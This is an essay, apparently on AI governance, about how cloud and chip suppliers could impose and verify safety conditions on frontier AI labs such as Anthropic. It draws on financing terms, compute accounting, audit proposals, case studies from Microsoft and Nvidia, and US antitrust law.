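Suppliers write much better conditions when their own money is at stake. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, and Rijo lists among them a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. They contain several conditions that a supplier could copy:

- Google's promised $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on certain compute agreements with third parties. Google can defer the money that is tied to revenue, as Zinner explains.
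- Amazon releases its promised $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches its capacity milestones.
- Broadcom charges 9% interest on the notes it accepts in place of rent, but 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period".

Broadcom has also made Anthropic's access to the expanded chip capacity conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, according to a Broadcom filing reported in Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

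An accountant can tell whether Anthropic has reached a revenue target, and the consequences of missing one are limited. If it misses one, Google defers a payment and Amazon holds back the next $5 billion. Broadcom keeps accepting notes during a breach, but every $1 billion of them costs Anthropic an extra $40 million in the first year. A safety condition could use all three methods. Compute suppliers already make a lab's money depend on its commercial performance, and there is no obvious legal reason they couldn't make it depend on safety too.

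It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's suppliers already have safety terms. Restrictions on use and rights to audit or suspend usually belong in the contract for the service itself, and Rijo's list contains no cloud contract and no agreement with SpaceX. The chip lease could contain such terms, but Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including chip prices and Google's revenue targets. Securities rules allow this only for information that is not material and that the company treats as confidential. A right to cut off Anthropic's compute on safety grounds would be hard to describe as immaterial. But the company makes the first judgement about what is material, so the blacked-out passages may still contain safety terms.

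### What the standard policies forbid

Even a customer with no special contract accepts an *acceptable-use policy*, the supplier's standard list of prohibited uses. Amazon's and Google's cloud policies are similar, and both prohibit illegal activity, violating other people's rights, and sending spam. The companies differ more in what they can do about a breach, which is mostly set out in their customer agreements.

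| Situation | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's agent breaks into another company's system | A breach, because the policy forbids violating the security of any computer system | Probably a breach, as a violation of others' legal rights |
| A lab skips its own safety tests | No breach in itself | No breach in itself |
| Notice before suspension | Amazon can suspend as soon as it gives notice | Google normally allows 24 hours to correct the violation, but can act at once to protect its systems |
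| Who decides | Amazon | Google |

Both companies wrote these rules for customers who might misuse a machine, not for those who might build something dangerous with it. Amazon's policy comes slightly closer to a safety condition, because Amazon may consider a customer's processes for preventing prohibited activity when it judges whether the customer has broken the policy. But this makes a lab's precautions relevant only once Amazon suspects a violation.

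California's SB 53 may have given both policies a wider reach than intended. It requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a lawyer could argue that a lab training a model in violation of its framework is using the cloud for something illegal. No provider should want to rely on this argument, because it would have to interpret California law by itself with a 24-hour deadline.

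Fast suspension makes much more sense against a spammer, who can send a million messages overnight, than against a lab whose auditor is two weeks late. Both companies' standard agreements allow 30 days to fix a serious breach that could end the contract, and that is a better model. Large customers also tend to negotiate their own terms, so a supplier that wants a safety condition for a frontier lab will have to write one specially.

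### From a slogan to a clause

The table starts from Musk's idea and makes it gradually easier to check.

| Draft | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The lab's AI must not harm humanity. | Nobody can say in advance what counts as harm. |
| The lab will develop its models responsibly. | The lab controls its own conduct, but the two companies may disagree about what is responsible. |
| The lab will follow its published safety framework. | There is now a text, but the lab can rewrite it, and the supplier can't see whether the lab follows it. |
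| An independent evaluator will review the lab's most capable model every quarter. | The supplier can tell whether the review took place, but the draft has no proof, judge or penalty. |

A full version, in plain words, might read:

1. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an independent evaluator will finish reviewing the most capable model in use anywhere in the lab, whether or not the lab has released it. The lab will answer the evaluator's criticisms in writing within another 30 days.
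2. The evaluator will send the supplier a signed certificate that identifies the model, gives the dates of the review and states what the lab withheld. A second certificate will confirm that the lab has answered. The supplier will not ask for the lab's code, data or test results.
3. If the lab misses a deadline, the supplier will send it a written notice, and the lab will have 30 days to put things right.
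4. If the companies disagree about whether the lab has kept its promise, an arbitrator whom they chose when they signed will decide within 15 days. The arbitrator will not decide whether the model is safe.
5. If the lab is still in breach, the supplier may take the steps in the attached schedule, in order. Taking them will not put the supplier in breach of the rest of the contract.
6. If a model on the supplier's machines is causing serious harm to outsiders, the supplier may suspend that model at once. The arbitrator will confirm or reverse the suspension within five days.
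7. If the supplier decides to overlook a breach, it will publish that decision within a week.

The first paragraph depends on the words "most capable". A lab could offer the evaluator last year's model while its researchers use a much stronger one, so the evaluator needs to see a list of the lab's models and confirm the choice in the certificate. The second paragraph deliberately gives the supplier less information than it might like, because a lab will sign more readily if a supplier that competes with it, such as Google, learns only that a review has taken place.

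The evaluator and the arbitrator should be different people, because an evaluator whose verdict could directly cost a lab billions of dollars would be under enormous pressure to soften it. Good evaluators are scarce, so some certificates will be late through no fault of the lab. The arbitrator should be able to extend the deadline when the evaluator admits causing the delay.

Paragraph 5 protects the supplier, because suspending supply without a contractual right to do so might let the lab end the contract. Under the last paragraph, the supplier could still waive a breach in return for a better price, but publication would let journalists and the lab's other suppliers ask about it.

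A reckless lab could still comply fully with this by answering the criticisms badly. A stricter supplier could also require the lab to carry out whatever the evaluator recommends, but this would effectively put the evaluator in charge of the lab, and few labs would agree to it.

### From a warning to a shutdown

The schedule in paragraph 5 could have four steps. The days run from the supplier's written notice, and the timing is for a lab that disputes the breach, loses and still does nothing.

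| Step | Earliest day | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 | Nothing yet |
| Freeze | 45 | The supplier delivers no new capacity, and the lab loses a discount |
| Partial suspension | 105 | The lab can't train new models on the supplier's machines, but can still serve customers and run safety tests |
| Notice to leave | 165 | The lab has 90 days to move before service ends, on day 255 |

A sudden cut-off would first hurt people who had nothing to do with the breach, though eight months is a long time to keep supplying a company that has broken its word. The SpaceX machines run Claude mainly for its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Before that deal, Anthropic was so short of compute that it limited how much customers could use. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of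 eightyfold a year (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic used the new machines to raise some of the limits, so losing them overnight would probably bring the limits back. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, many of which can leave with little or no notice.

A sudden cut-off could also make the lab less safe. Safety researchers need compute to test models, and the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour need it to run. A lab that loses a third of its compute in a day has to divide the rest between this safety work, its paying customers and its next model, and a supplier can't assume that safety will come first. The lab might also rush to copy its model weights to any provider with spare capacity, even if its security is weak.

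A partial suspension that stops only training would avoid much of this damage. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, and the company spent considerably more on compute for developing future models. Stopping training would therefore affect the larger share of the lab's computing, which is also the share that produces more dangerous models. However, a lab with several suppliers could get round the suspension by training elsewhere and using the suspending supplier's machines to serve customers, though rearranging its work would take time and money.

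The freeze is useful only while the supplier still has something to deliver. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering its capacity in December 2026, so a freeze in January 2027 would withhold nothing. A freeze on the Google chips due between 2028 and 2031 would hurt Anthropic far more.

#### Money

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual fine that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it caused, and a supplier usually loses nothing it can measure when a lab skips a review. A discount for compliance is probably safer, because a lab that breaches then pays the ordinary price. If the supplier in the earlier example, which earns $6 billion a year from the lab, took 4% off in every quarter with a punctual review, a late one would cost the lab about $60 million, much more than most reviews would cost. The supplier could also withhold the discount without interrupting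 anyone's service.

The contract must also settle who pays for suspended machines. If a lab that owes minimum payments, such as Anthropic, had to keep paying during a suspension, the supplier could rent the same machines to someone else and be paid twice for them. If the lab could stop paying, the supplier would lose so much revenue that it would hesitate to suspend any machines.

As a compromise, the lab could keep paying, minus whatever the supplier earns from other customers. Suppose the supplier in the example suspends half the lab's machines for a month. The lab would normally owe $250 million for them, but if the supplier rents them out for $200 million, the lab pays only $50 million. The supplier should also promise not to use the machines for its own models, so that it gains no compute by finding a breach.

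Lenders have a similar temptation, since one that earns 13% during a breach and 9% otherwise has a financial reason to declare a breach. This is another argument for letting an arbitrator decide. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic's filing acknowledges potential conflicts of interest in the loan.

A determined lab could exploit the delays. If it needs another three months to finish a training run, it might ignore the warning, accept the freeze and finish before the suspension begins. Or it might miss every deadline and fix each breach on the 29th day. The contract could deter both tactics by letting the supplier go straight to partial suspension after a third late review in two years, or when the arbitrator finds that the lab missed a review on purpose.

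### Subletting, resale and copied weights

A lab could keep all these promises and still pass its compute to a developer that has made none. The contract therefore needs a clause requiring the lab to get the supplier's consent before transferring compute to anyone else. Governments that sell artillery shells need the same kind of clause, but compute can change hands in more ways than shells can.

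The simplest way is subletting. AI developers increasingly rent machines to one another. In July 2026, Meta was in early talks to lease $10 billion of compute to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026). Willison notes that Google, which supplies Anthropic, has bought capacity from SpaceX. A lab that must pay for machines whether or not it uses them also has a strong incentive to sublet any it doesn't need.

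A workable term would let the lab sublet more than, say, 1,000 chips only to a company that signs the same safety condition. The supplier would have 15 days to object, and could do so only if the subtenant had not signed or had broken such a condition before. An unlimited veto would let a supplier with its own models decide which of its competitors get spare compute.

The resale clause must also distinguish subletting from ordinary business. Everyone who asks Claude a question is in some sense using Anthropic's rented chips, but Google should not have to approve each user. The clause should therefore apply when an outside developer trains or runs its own model on the machines, even if the lab does the training for the developer.

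#### Chips that change hands

Chip sales are harder to control, partly because the lab may not be the buyer. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company, set up for this one transaction, that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing the company, secured by its assets. If Anthropic stopped paying and the lenders had the chips sold to recover their money, a promise from Anthropic alone would not cover the sale.

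Broadcom could ask the new company and its lenders to sell only to buyers who accept the same safety condition. The lenders would probably object, because fewer eligible buyers means a lower price. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the banks' share of the loan, so it might have to make up part of the difference itself. This is one reason a chip seller might not want a resale clause.

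The law also limits a seller's control after a sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product can't use its patent to enforce restrictions on how the product is later used or resold. A chip seller can still sue its buyer for breach of contract, but it generally has no claim against a later buyer who never signed anything. The contract can require each buyer to obtain the same promise from the next, but the seller loses that protection once one buyer fails to do so.

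Leasing works better, because the lessor still owns the chips and can object if the lessee tries to transfer them. But the lessee may be only a subsidiary of the lab. Rijo reports that an Anthropic subsidiary, not Anthropic itself, owes Broadcom the rent under their equipment lease. A subsidiary can promise to keep the chips in a particular building, but it may have no say over how its parent tests models. A supplier that wants a safety condition in such a lease therefore needs the parent to sign too.

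#### Model weights

A supplier should not require a lab like Anthropic, which runs its models on several clouds at once, to ask permission before copying a model's weights to another provider. If every provider could veto copies, each could stop the lab from leaving, and the safety condition would become a way to trap customers.

Notice and a security standard are easier to justify. The lab would promise to store the weights of its most capable models only with providers that meet an agreed security standard, and to give the evaluator a current list of where the copies are. The evaluator would tell the supplier only whether every location meets the standard. A supplier that provided little of a model's training compute has a weaker claim to such a promise than one that provided nearly all of it. Switzerland similarly drops its conditions when its share of a weapon is small. But a percentage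 threshold would encourage labs to spread training thinly across suppliers, so asking the same of every covered model is simpler.

These promises become very weak once the contract has ended. The supplier can write them to continue afterward, but it no longer has computing capacity to freeze or a discount to withdraw, and it would struggle to prove in court that it had lost money. It would have no contract with a thief who copied the weights, or with a developer that trained its own model elsewhere using the lab's published methods. Once a lab has released weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, the supplier can't recall them by switching off the machines that made them.

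## Checking that the lab keeps its word

Under the draft contract, the supplier learns only that an evaluator has signed a certificate. A cautious lab may not agree to more, but a supplier with billions of dollars at stake will want to check whether the certificate is consistent with its own records and whether the lab is keeping its promises about subletting and storage. How much the supplier can check depends mostly on whether it still runs the machines.

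### What a cloud provider already knows

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a lab without opening its files, because it keeps records to bill accurately, maintain the machines and catch fraud. In 2024 Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, worked out what else providers could learn from those records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? |
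|---|---|---|
| Names, identity documents, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, but a dishonest customer can falsify much of it |
| Number and type of machines, hours of use | How much computing the customer could have done | Yes, and the customer can hardly alter it |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or like serving users | Yes, for maintenance |
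| How hard each chip is working | The same, more precisely | Some providers collect it |
| Code, data and model settings | Whether the lab ran a particular safety test | No, by design |

Identity is the easy part to verify with a frontier lab, since Google already knows that it is renting to Anthropic. It is harder to verify when the customer is an unfamiliar reseller or subtenant. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers copy the stricter checks banks make on risky clients. These can include finding out who ultimately owns the company and commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

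*Compute accounting* estimates how much computing a customer has done. At its simplest, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and the share of that speed the customer achieved. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the lab gets 40% of that speed out of them. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

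A provider that doesn't know how busy the chips were can leave out the 0.40 utilization factor. The result, about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations, is the most computing the lab can have done on those machines, so no training run there can have been larger. Counters inside the chips, or measurements of power and network traffic, would narrow the estimate. American rules have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for closer attention to a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats the usual argument for such thresholds, that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks and that outsiders can measure it early.

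*Workload classification* means guessing what the computing was for. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of linked chips working at a fairly constant speed. The chips exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside world, whereas serving users involves constant internet traffic. Researchers have trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs to recognise such differences, and it distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. Classifying jobs in real data centres would probably be harder, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of machine.

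Work since 2024 suggests that counting a lab's compute is more practical than it had seemed, and that classifying the compute by use is less informative. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists the amount of compute and its division between training and serving among the things outsiders could verify then or soon after. But labs now do much of their research by running finished models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) count internal coding agents as *inference* (running a model rather than training it), along with the practice attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. A provider might therefore correctly conclude that a lab is mostly doing inference without knowing whether it is serving customers or using its models to build the next one.

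No provider sees all of a lab's work. Amazon's records of Anthropic's work may be accurate but leave out a training run that Anthropic does on Google's cloud.

### How often a warning is right

Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice. To see why, suppose that 10% of labs are in breach of a safety condition, and that a check catches 80% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of compliant labs. In 1,000 checks, 100 would concern a lab in breach and 900 a compliant one. The supplier would rightly flag 80 of the first group and wrongly flag 45 of the second, so 80 of its 125 warnings, or 64%, would be right.

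A supplier that had read "5% false alarms" might have expected 95%. The result is lower because compliant labs outnumber the others nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false warnings. In general, if b is the share of labs in breach, c the share of breaches the check catches and f the share of compliant labs it wrongly flags, the share of warnings that are right is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

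| Labs in breach | Right warnings per 1,000 checks | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |

When fewer labs are in breach, a warning is more likely to be a false alarm. Nobody knows the true share of labs in breach, so a supplier can't tell which row of the table applies.

If a second check with the same error rates also flags the lab, the chance that the lab is in breach rises from 64% to about 97%. This works only if the two checks go wrong for different reasons, since running the same software twice on the same data would just repeat the mistake. Requiring both checks to flag a lab also means missing more breaches, because two checks that each catch 80% of breaches will both catch only 64% of them.

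A lab that always complies still has about a one in three chance of at least one false warning if it undergoes this check every quarter for two years. A supplier should therefore respond to a first warning by asking the lab for an explanation, and impose penalties only after an arbitrator has reviewed the warning.

### What Microsoft found out about an army

Microsoft has had to use its own records to investigate a customer, although the customer was a military, not a lab. After press reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft conducted an internal review, and an outside firm did further fact-finding. Microsoft and the firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, the company announced in May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers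 did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

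Microsoft presumably had many of those records in May. But a storage bill doesn't show that the stored files are phone calls, so the bill would have looked ordinary until someone told Microsoft what to look for. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Employees had been raising concerns for months, but *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed with bringing about the decision.

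The customer also moved its data before the investigation led Microsoft to act. According to *The Guardian*'s sources, cited by GeekWire, the unit moved the data out in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks later. A lab could not move a training run that fast, but it could copy a finished model.

The case suggests that usage records are much more useful for checking an accusation than for finding grounds for one. If an employee told a cloud provider that a lab had trained a powerful model in June and kept it from the evaluator, the provider could check whether a run of that size took place in June. Without the tip, the run would look like ordinary use by a paying customer. Suppliers therefore need a way to receive tips. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the affair, describes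 a new channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously about how the company develops and deploys its technology. A compute supplier could open a similar channel to the lab's staff, its evaluators and outsiders, and require the lab not to punish anyone for using it.

### What a chip seller can find out

A chip seller has no usage records from machines that someone else runs. It knows what it sold and to whom, but the direct buyer is often a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers and resells them. To learn more, the seller has to ask, visit, or get information from the chip itself.

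The simplest thing a chip could report is its location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow for reasons unrelated to distance. This check might show that a chip is in the right part of the world, but not which building it is in. The chip must also be able to prove that it sent the reply.

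Other hardware checks would reveal more, but most of them are further from being ready for use. The table shows the status of each, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board described it in 2025.

| Method | What it would show | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly or precisely where the chips are | Feasible then or soon |
| *Confidential computing*, which seals off a computation from everyone, including the machine's owner | That agreed software ran on a private model, and with what result | In the newest chips, and good enough for some checks |
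| Tamper-detecting meters added to existing machines | Power use and communication patterns, but nothing about the content of the work | Proposed |
| New chips with verification built in | In principle, any property of the computation | Years away |

Experts disagree widely about the last of these. The most optimistic estimate the board heard was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it can't be done. But they were considering checks between rival states, where each side might expect the other to take the hardware apart. A lab that has signed a contract with its supplier and wants to buy more chips next year is easier to check, and cruder tools may well be enough, particularly if an inspector can also visit.

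### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, does visit customers. Its best-documented difficulty is with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* calls Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips. American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped move some of that hardware to China in breach of export controls. The US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, though Megaspeed maintains that its business was lawful (The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

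In November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". But according to an account that the website Crypto News Navigator reposted that December, Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand chips of the newest type, Blackwell, in Megaspeed's data centres, although Blackwell products made up more than half of what Megaspeed had imported. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that nothing had gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. To show that all the chips are where they should be, an inspector has to count them and compare the total with the invoices.

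A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the customer seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). If so, the attempt to inspect was useful, because an unexplained refusal is a warning. But American investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and EconoTimes reports that Nvidia stopped the sales after that request. Without the government's inquiry, Nvidia might have kept selling to Megaspeed for longer.

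Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban, about a sixth of everything it reportedly acquired (Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A chip seller's ban works on resellers only if their contracts include it and somebody checks their deliveries.

Nvidia can control those partners. In late November 2026, it told them to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after new US export curbs took effect. The manufacturers Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Stopping deliveries to four whole countries is a blunt measure, and a seller that could track its chips to each customer would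 need it less.

A chip seller that wanted to enforce a safety condition could visit the agreed data centre, if the lab let it in, and count carefully to check that the lab's chips are there. It would learn nothing from the visit about how the lab tests its models.

### Audited accounts of compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the labs themselves should keep the records, with an independent auditor to check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, set out the general argument, and Larsen and Dean published a detailed version a week later. It has four steps:

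1. The lab logs every job that runs on its machines, with the type and number of chips, the hours, the person or account responsible, and, for research jobs, the code and data.
2. The lab sorts the jobs by purpose, using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and converts different chips into a common unit.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and short descriptions of, say, 30 research projects drawn at random from those it says do not make its models more capable.
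4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The most important distinction is between *capabilities* work, which makes models more powerful, and everything else. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean give two invented disclosures, one for a lab that is racing and one for a lab that limits capabilities work to a fifth of its compute.

| Use of compute | Racing | Capped |
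|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Software that watches for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal's main purpose is to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A supplier might want the records even if it doesn't share that aim. Lifland points out that checking a safeguard often means also checking compute, because a promise to monitor every model is worth little if the auditor doesn't know about all the machines on which models run. So the auditor must confirm that the machines it can see are doing what the lab claims, and that the lab isn't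 using any others.

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough for a lab under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, a lab with a million chips could have 60,000 unaccounted for. Heim and colleagues calculated that about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 90 days. An audit with that margin could show convincingly that a lab had cut its capabilities research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it could not rule out one unreported training run.

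Compute suppliers could reduce the error, because they have independent evidence of how many machines the lab has. An auditor could ask each supplier to confirm how many chip-hours it delivered, just as financial auditors ask a company's bank to confirm its balance. Suppose a lab's log shows 700 million chip-hours for the quarter, while its three suppliers confirm 300 million, 250 million and 180 million. The lab would have to explain the missing 30 million, about 4% of the total, though broken machines may account for much of it. No supplier has to see another's figures or the lab's log. A lab that runs its own data centres would need a different check, perhaps against the records of whoever sold it the chips.

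### Between compute and safety

Even if all of this worked perfectly and everyone knew what every chip was doing, a supplier still wouldn't know whether the lab was careful. The invented racing lab uses 4% of its compute to watch for misuse, but that figure doesn't show whether the software catches anyone. A useless safety test might also use far more compute than an excellent one.

Compute records can still show where a certificate or a promise looks doubtful.

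| What the lab promised | What compute records can show | What someone else must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly review of its most capable model | Whether the lab finished a larger training run after training the model named in the certificate | Whether the evaluator tested the right model, and tested it well |
| Monitoring of its internal agents | How much compute the monitoring uses | Whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent |
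| No subletting without consent | Which accounts use the machines | Whose models they are running |
| Weights stored only in approved places | Large transfers out of the data centre | What the lab transferred |

The first row is probably the most useful. If the provider saw an unusually large training run end in May, but the June certificate names a model from January, the provider can ask the evaluator what happened to the newer model. It may have been a failure that nobody uses, and the evaluator can find that out and tell the provider without revealing anything else about the model.

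Evaluators working inside the lab are the obvious choice for the last column. Confidential computing could also help. The evaluator and the lab would agree on a program, the lab would supply its model and the evaluator its questions, and each would learn only the result. The lab could then prove which test it had run and what the model scored, but somebody would still have to judge whether the test was any good. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in ordinary commercial use.

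Consulting firms may also want the job. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) recommends a permanent role for outside overseers of AI compute, and points to the monitored computing environment of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The firm helped design that environment and discloses its interest in the recommendation. The paper leaves open how to accredit overseers, control their conflicts of interest, and stop a few firms from dominating the work, and who pays when an overseer gets it wrong. A supplier that hired an overseer tomorrow would have to settle all of these questions in the contract. A firm that can audit chips also isn't necessarily competent to judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk, so the lab would probably need an overseer for the compute and a separate evaluator for the models.

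### Whether checking breaches confidentiality

Labs have good reasons not to let a supplier inspect their operations, particularly one that sells competing models. Even the records a provider already has are sensitive. If Google saw a steady run on 100,000 chips begin in March, it could guess when Anthropic's next model would be released and how large it would be. Heim and colleagues add that some technical records might reveal details of the customer's data, even if the provider never opens that data.

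Some of the lab's customers, such as hospitals or banks, may have arranged for *zero data retention*, which means the lab doesn't keep their conversations. Larsen and Dean would leave those conversations out of the log, so an auditor would have to classify the work from the account, the model and the volume of text. This makes the audit less certain, but a safety condition that required the lab to keep every conversation would force it to break its promises to customers who had done nothing wrong.

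Providers would also suffer if customers thought they snooped. Smith told Microsoft's staff that privacy has business value because customers need to trust the company's services. Large providers generally look at customer data only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels them. A supplier that demanded to read a lab's code would alarm its other customers.

On the other hand, confidentiality also protects careless labs. Microsoft's privacy commitments were part of the reason it didn't know what the Israeli unit was storing, and the people whose phone calls the unit allegedly kept had no say in those commitments. People who might be harmed by a frontier model have no say in a lab's cloud contract either. Their interest in having someone check the lab's practices seems stronger than the lab's interest in complete confidentiality.

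A supplier's interest in checking on a lab is no stronger than the lab's interest in keeping its competitors out, and a contract can respect both. Microsoft disabled an Israeli military unit's services without reading its files, so a supplier can sometimes act on business records alone. Where those aren't enough, an independent auditor can read the lab's logs. The suppliers would give the auditor their delivery totals, and the auditor would tell them only whether the logs match those totals and whether the lab has kept its promises. An auditor holding detailed logs from several labs would be an attractive target for spies, so it should read the logs on each lab's premises and take away only its conclusions.

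The records a provider keeps on its customers also need protection. Heim and colleagues want providers to state clearly in their terms of service how they will collect, store and use such data. With a provider like Google, the contract should also bar anyone who works on Google's models from seeing Anthropic's usage records, and limit how long Google may hold them. Anthropic couldn't verify Google's compliance from outside, just as Google can't verify Anthropic's safety tests, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for an auditor inside Google too.

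## Acting alone or together under antitrust law

A well-written condition and good records won't help a supplier much if the lab can rent the same machines from a competitor that has no such condition. Suppose the lab from the earlier example, with revenue of $40 billion a year, gets 10% of its compute from each of three suppliers and could replace any one of them within a month by renting more from the other two. Losing one supplier would cost it about $330 million, so it won't spend $1 billion to meet that supplier's safety condition. If all three refused to supply it, the lab would face the $6 billion loss from the earlier example and have good reason to comply.

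Acting together also costs each supplier less, because the lab can't take its business to a competitor. But antitrust law is meant to prevent companies from taking away a customer's alternatives. In the United States, a company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. If the joint refusal were illegal and cost the lab $6 billion, any one supplier could owe the full $18 billion, about nine years of its revenue from that lab.

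### A supplier's freedom to choose its customers

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose whom it sells to, and may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Colgate had refused to supply dealers who sold its products below the prices it set. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider may announce that it won't rent machines to frontier labs that have no independent evaluator, and then turn those labs away.

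The *Colgate* rule covers refusals but not contracts. Once a lab signs a safety condition, the two companies have an agreement, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge nearly all agreements between a supplier and its customer by the *rule of reason*, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A lab challenging the condition would have to show that it harmed competition in the market as a whole, not just that it was expensive to meet. The challenge would probably fail, since several large cloud providers compete for the lab's business.

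Section 2 of the Act forbids companies to gain or keep monopoly power by shutting out competitors. American courts seldom find monopoly power when a company has less than half the market. No cloud provider clearly has monopoly power. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is more likely to have it.

Even a monopolist can usually refuse to sell. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Court described the case as at or near the limit of what section 2 covers. A chip seller that turned down profitable orders over safety might look a little like the Aspen company. But the refusal would strengthen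 a monopoly only if the refused labs competed with the seller, and Nvidia would mostly be weakening its own customers.

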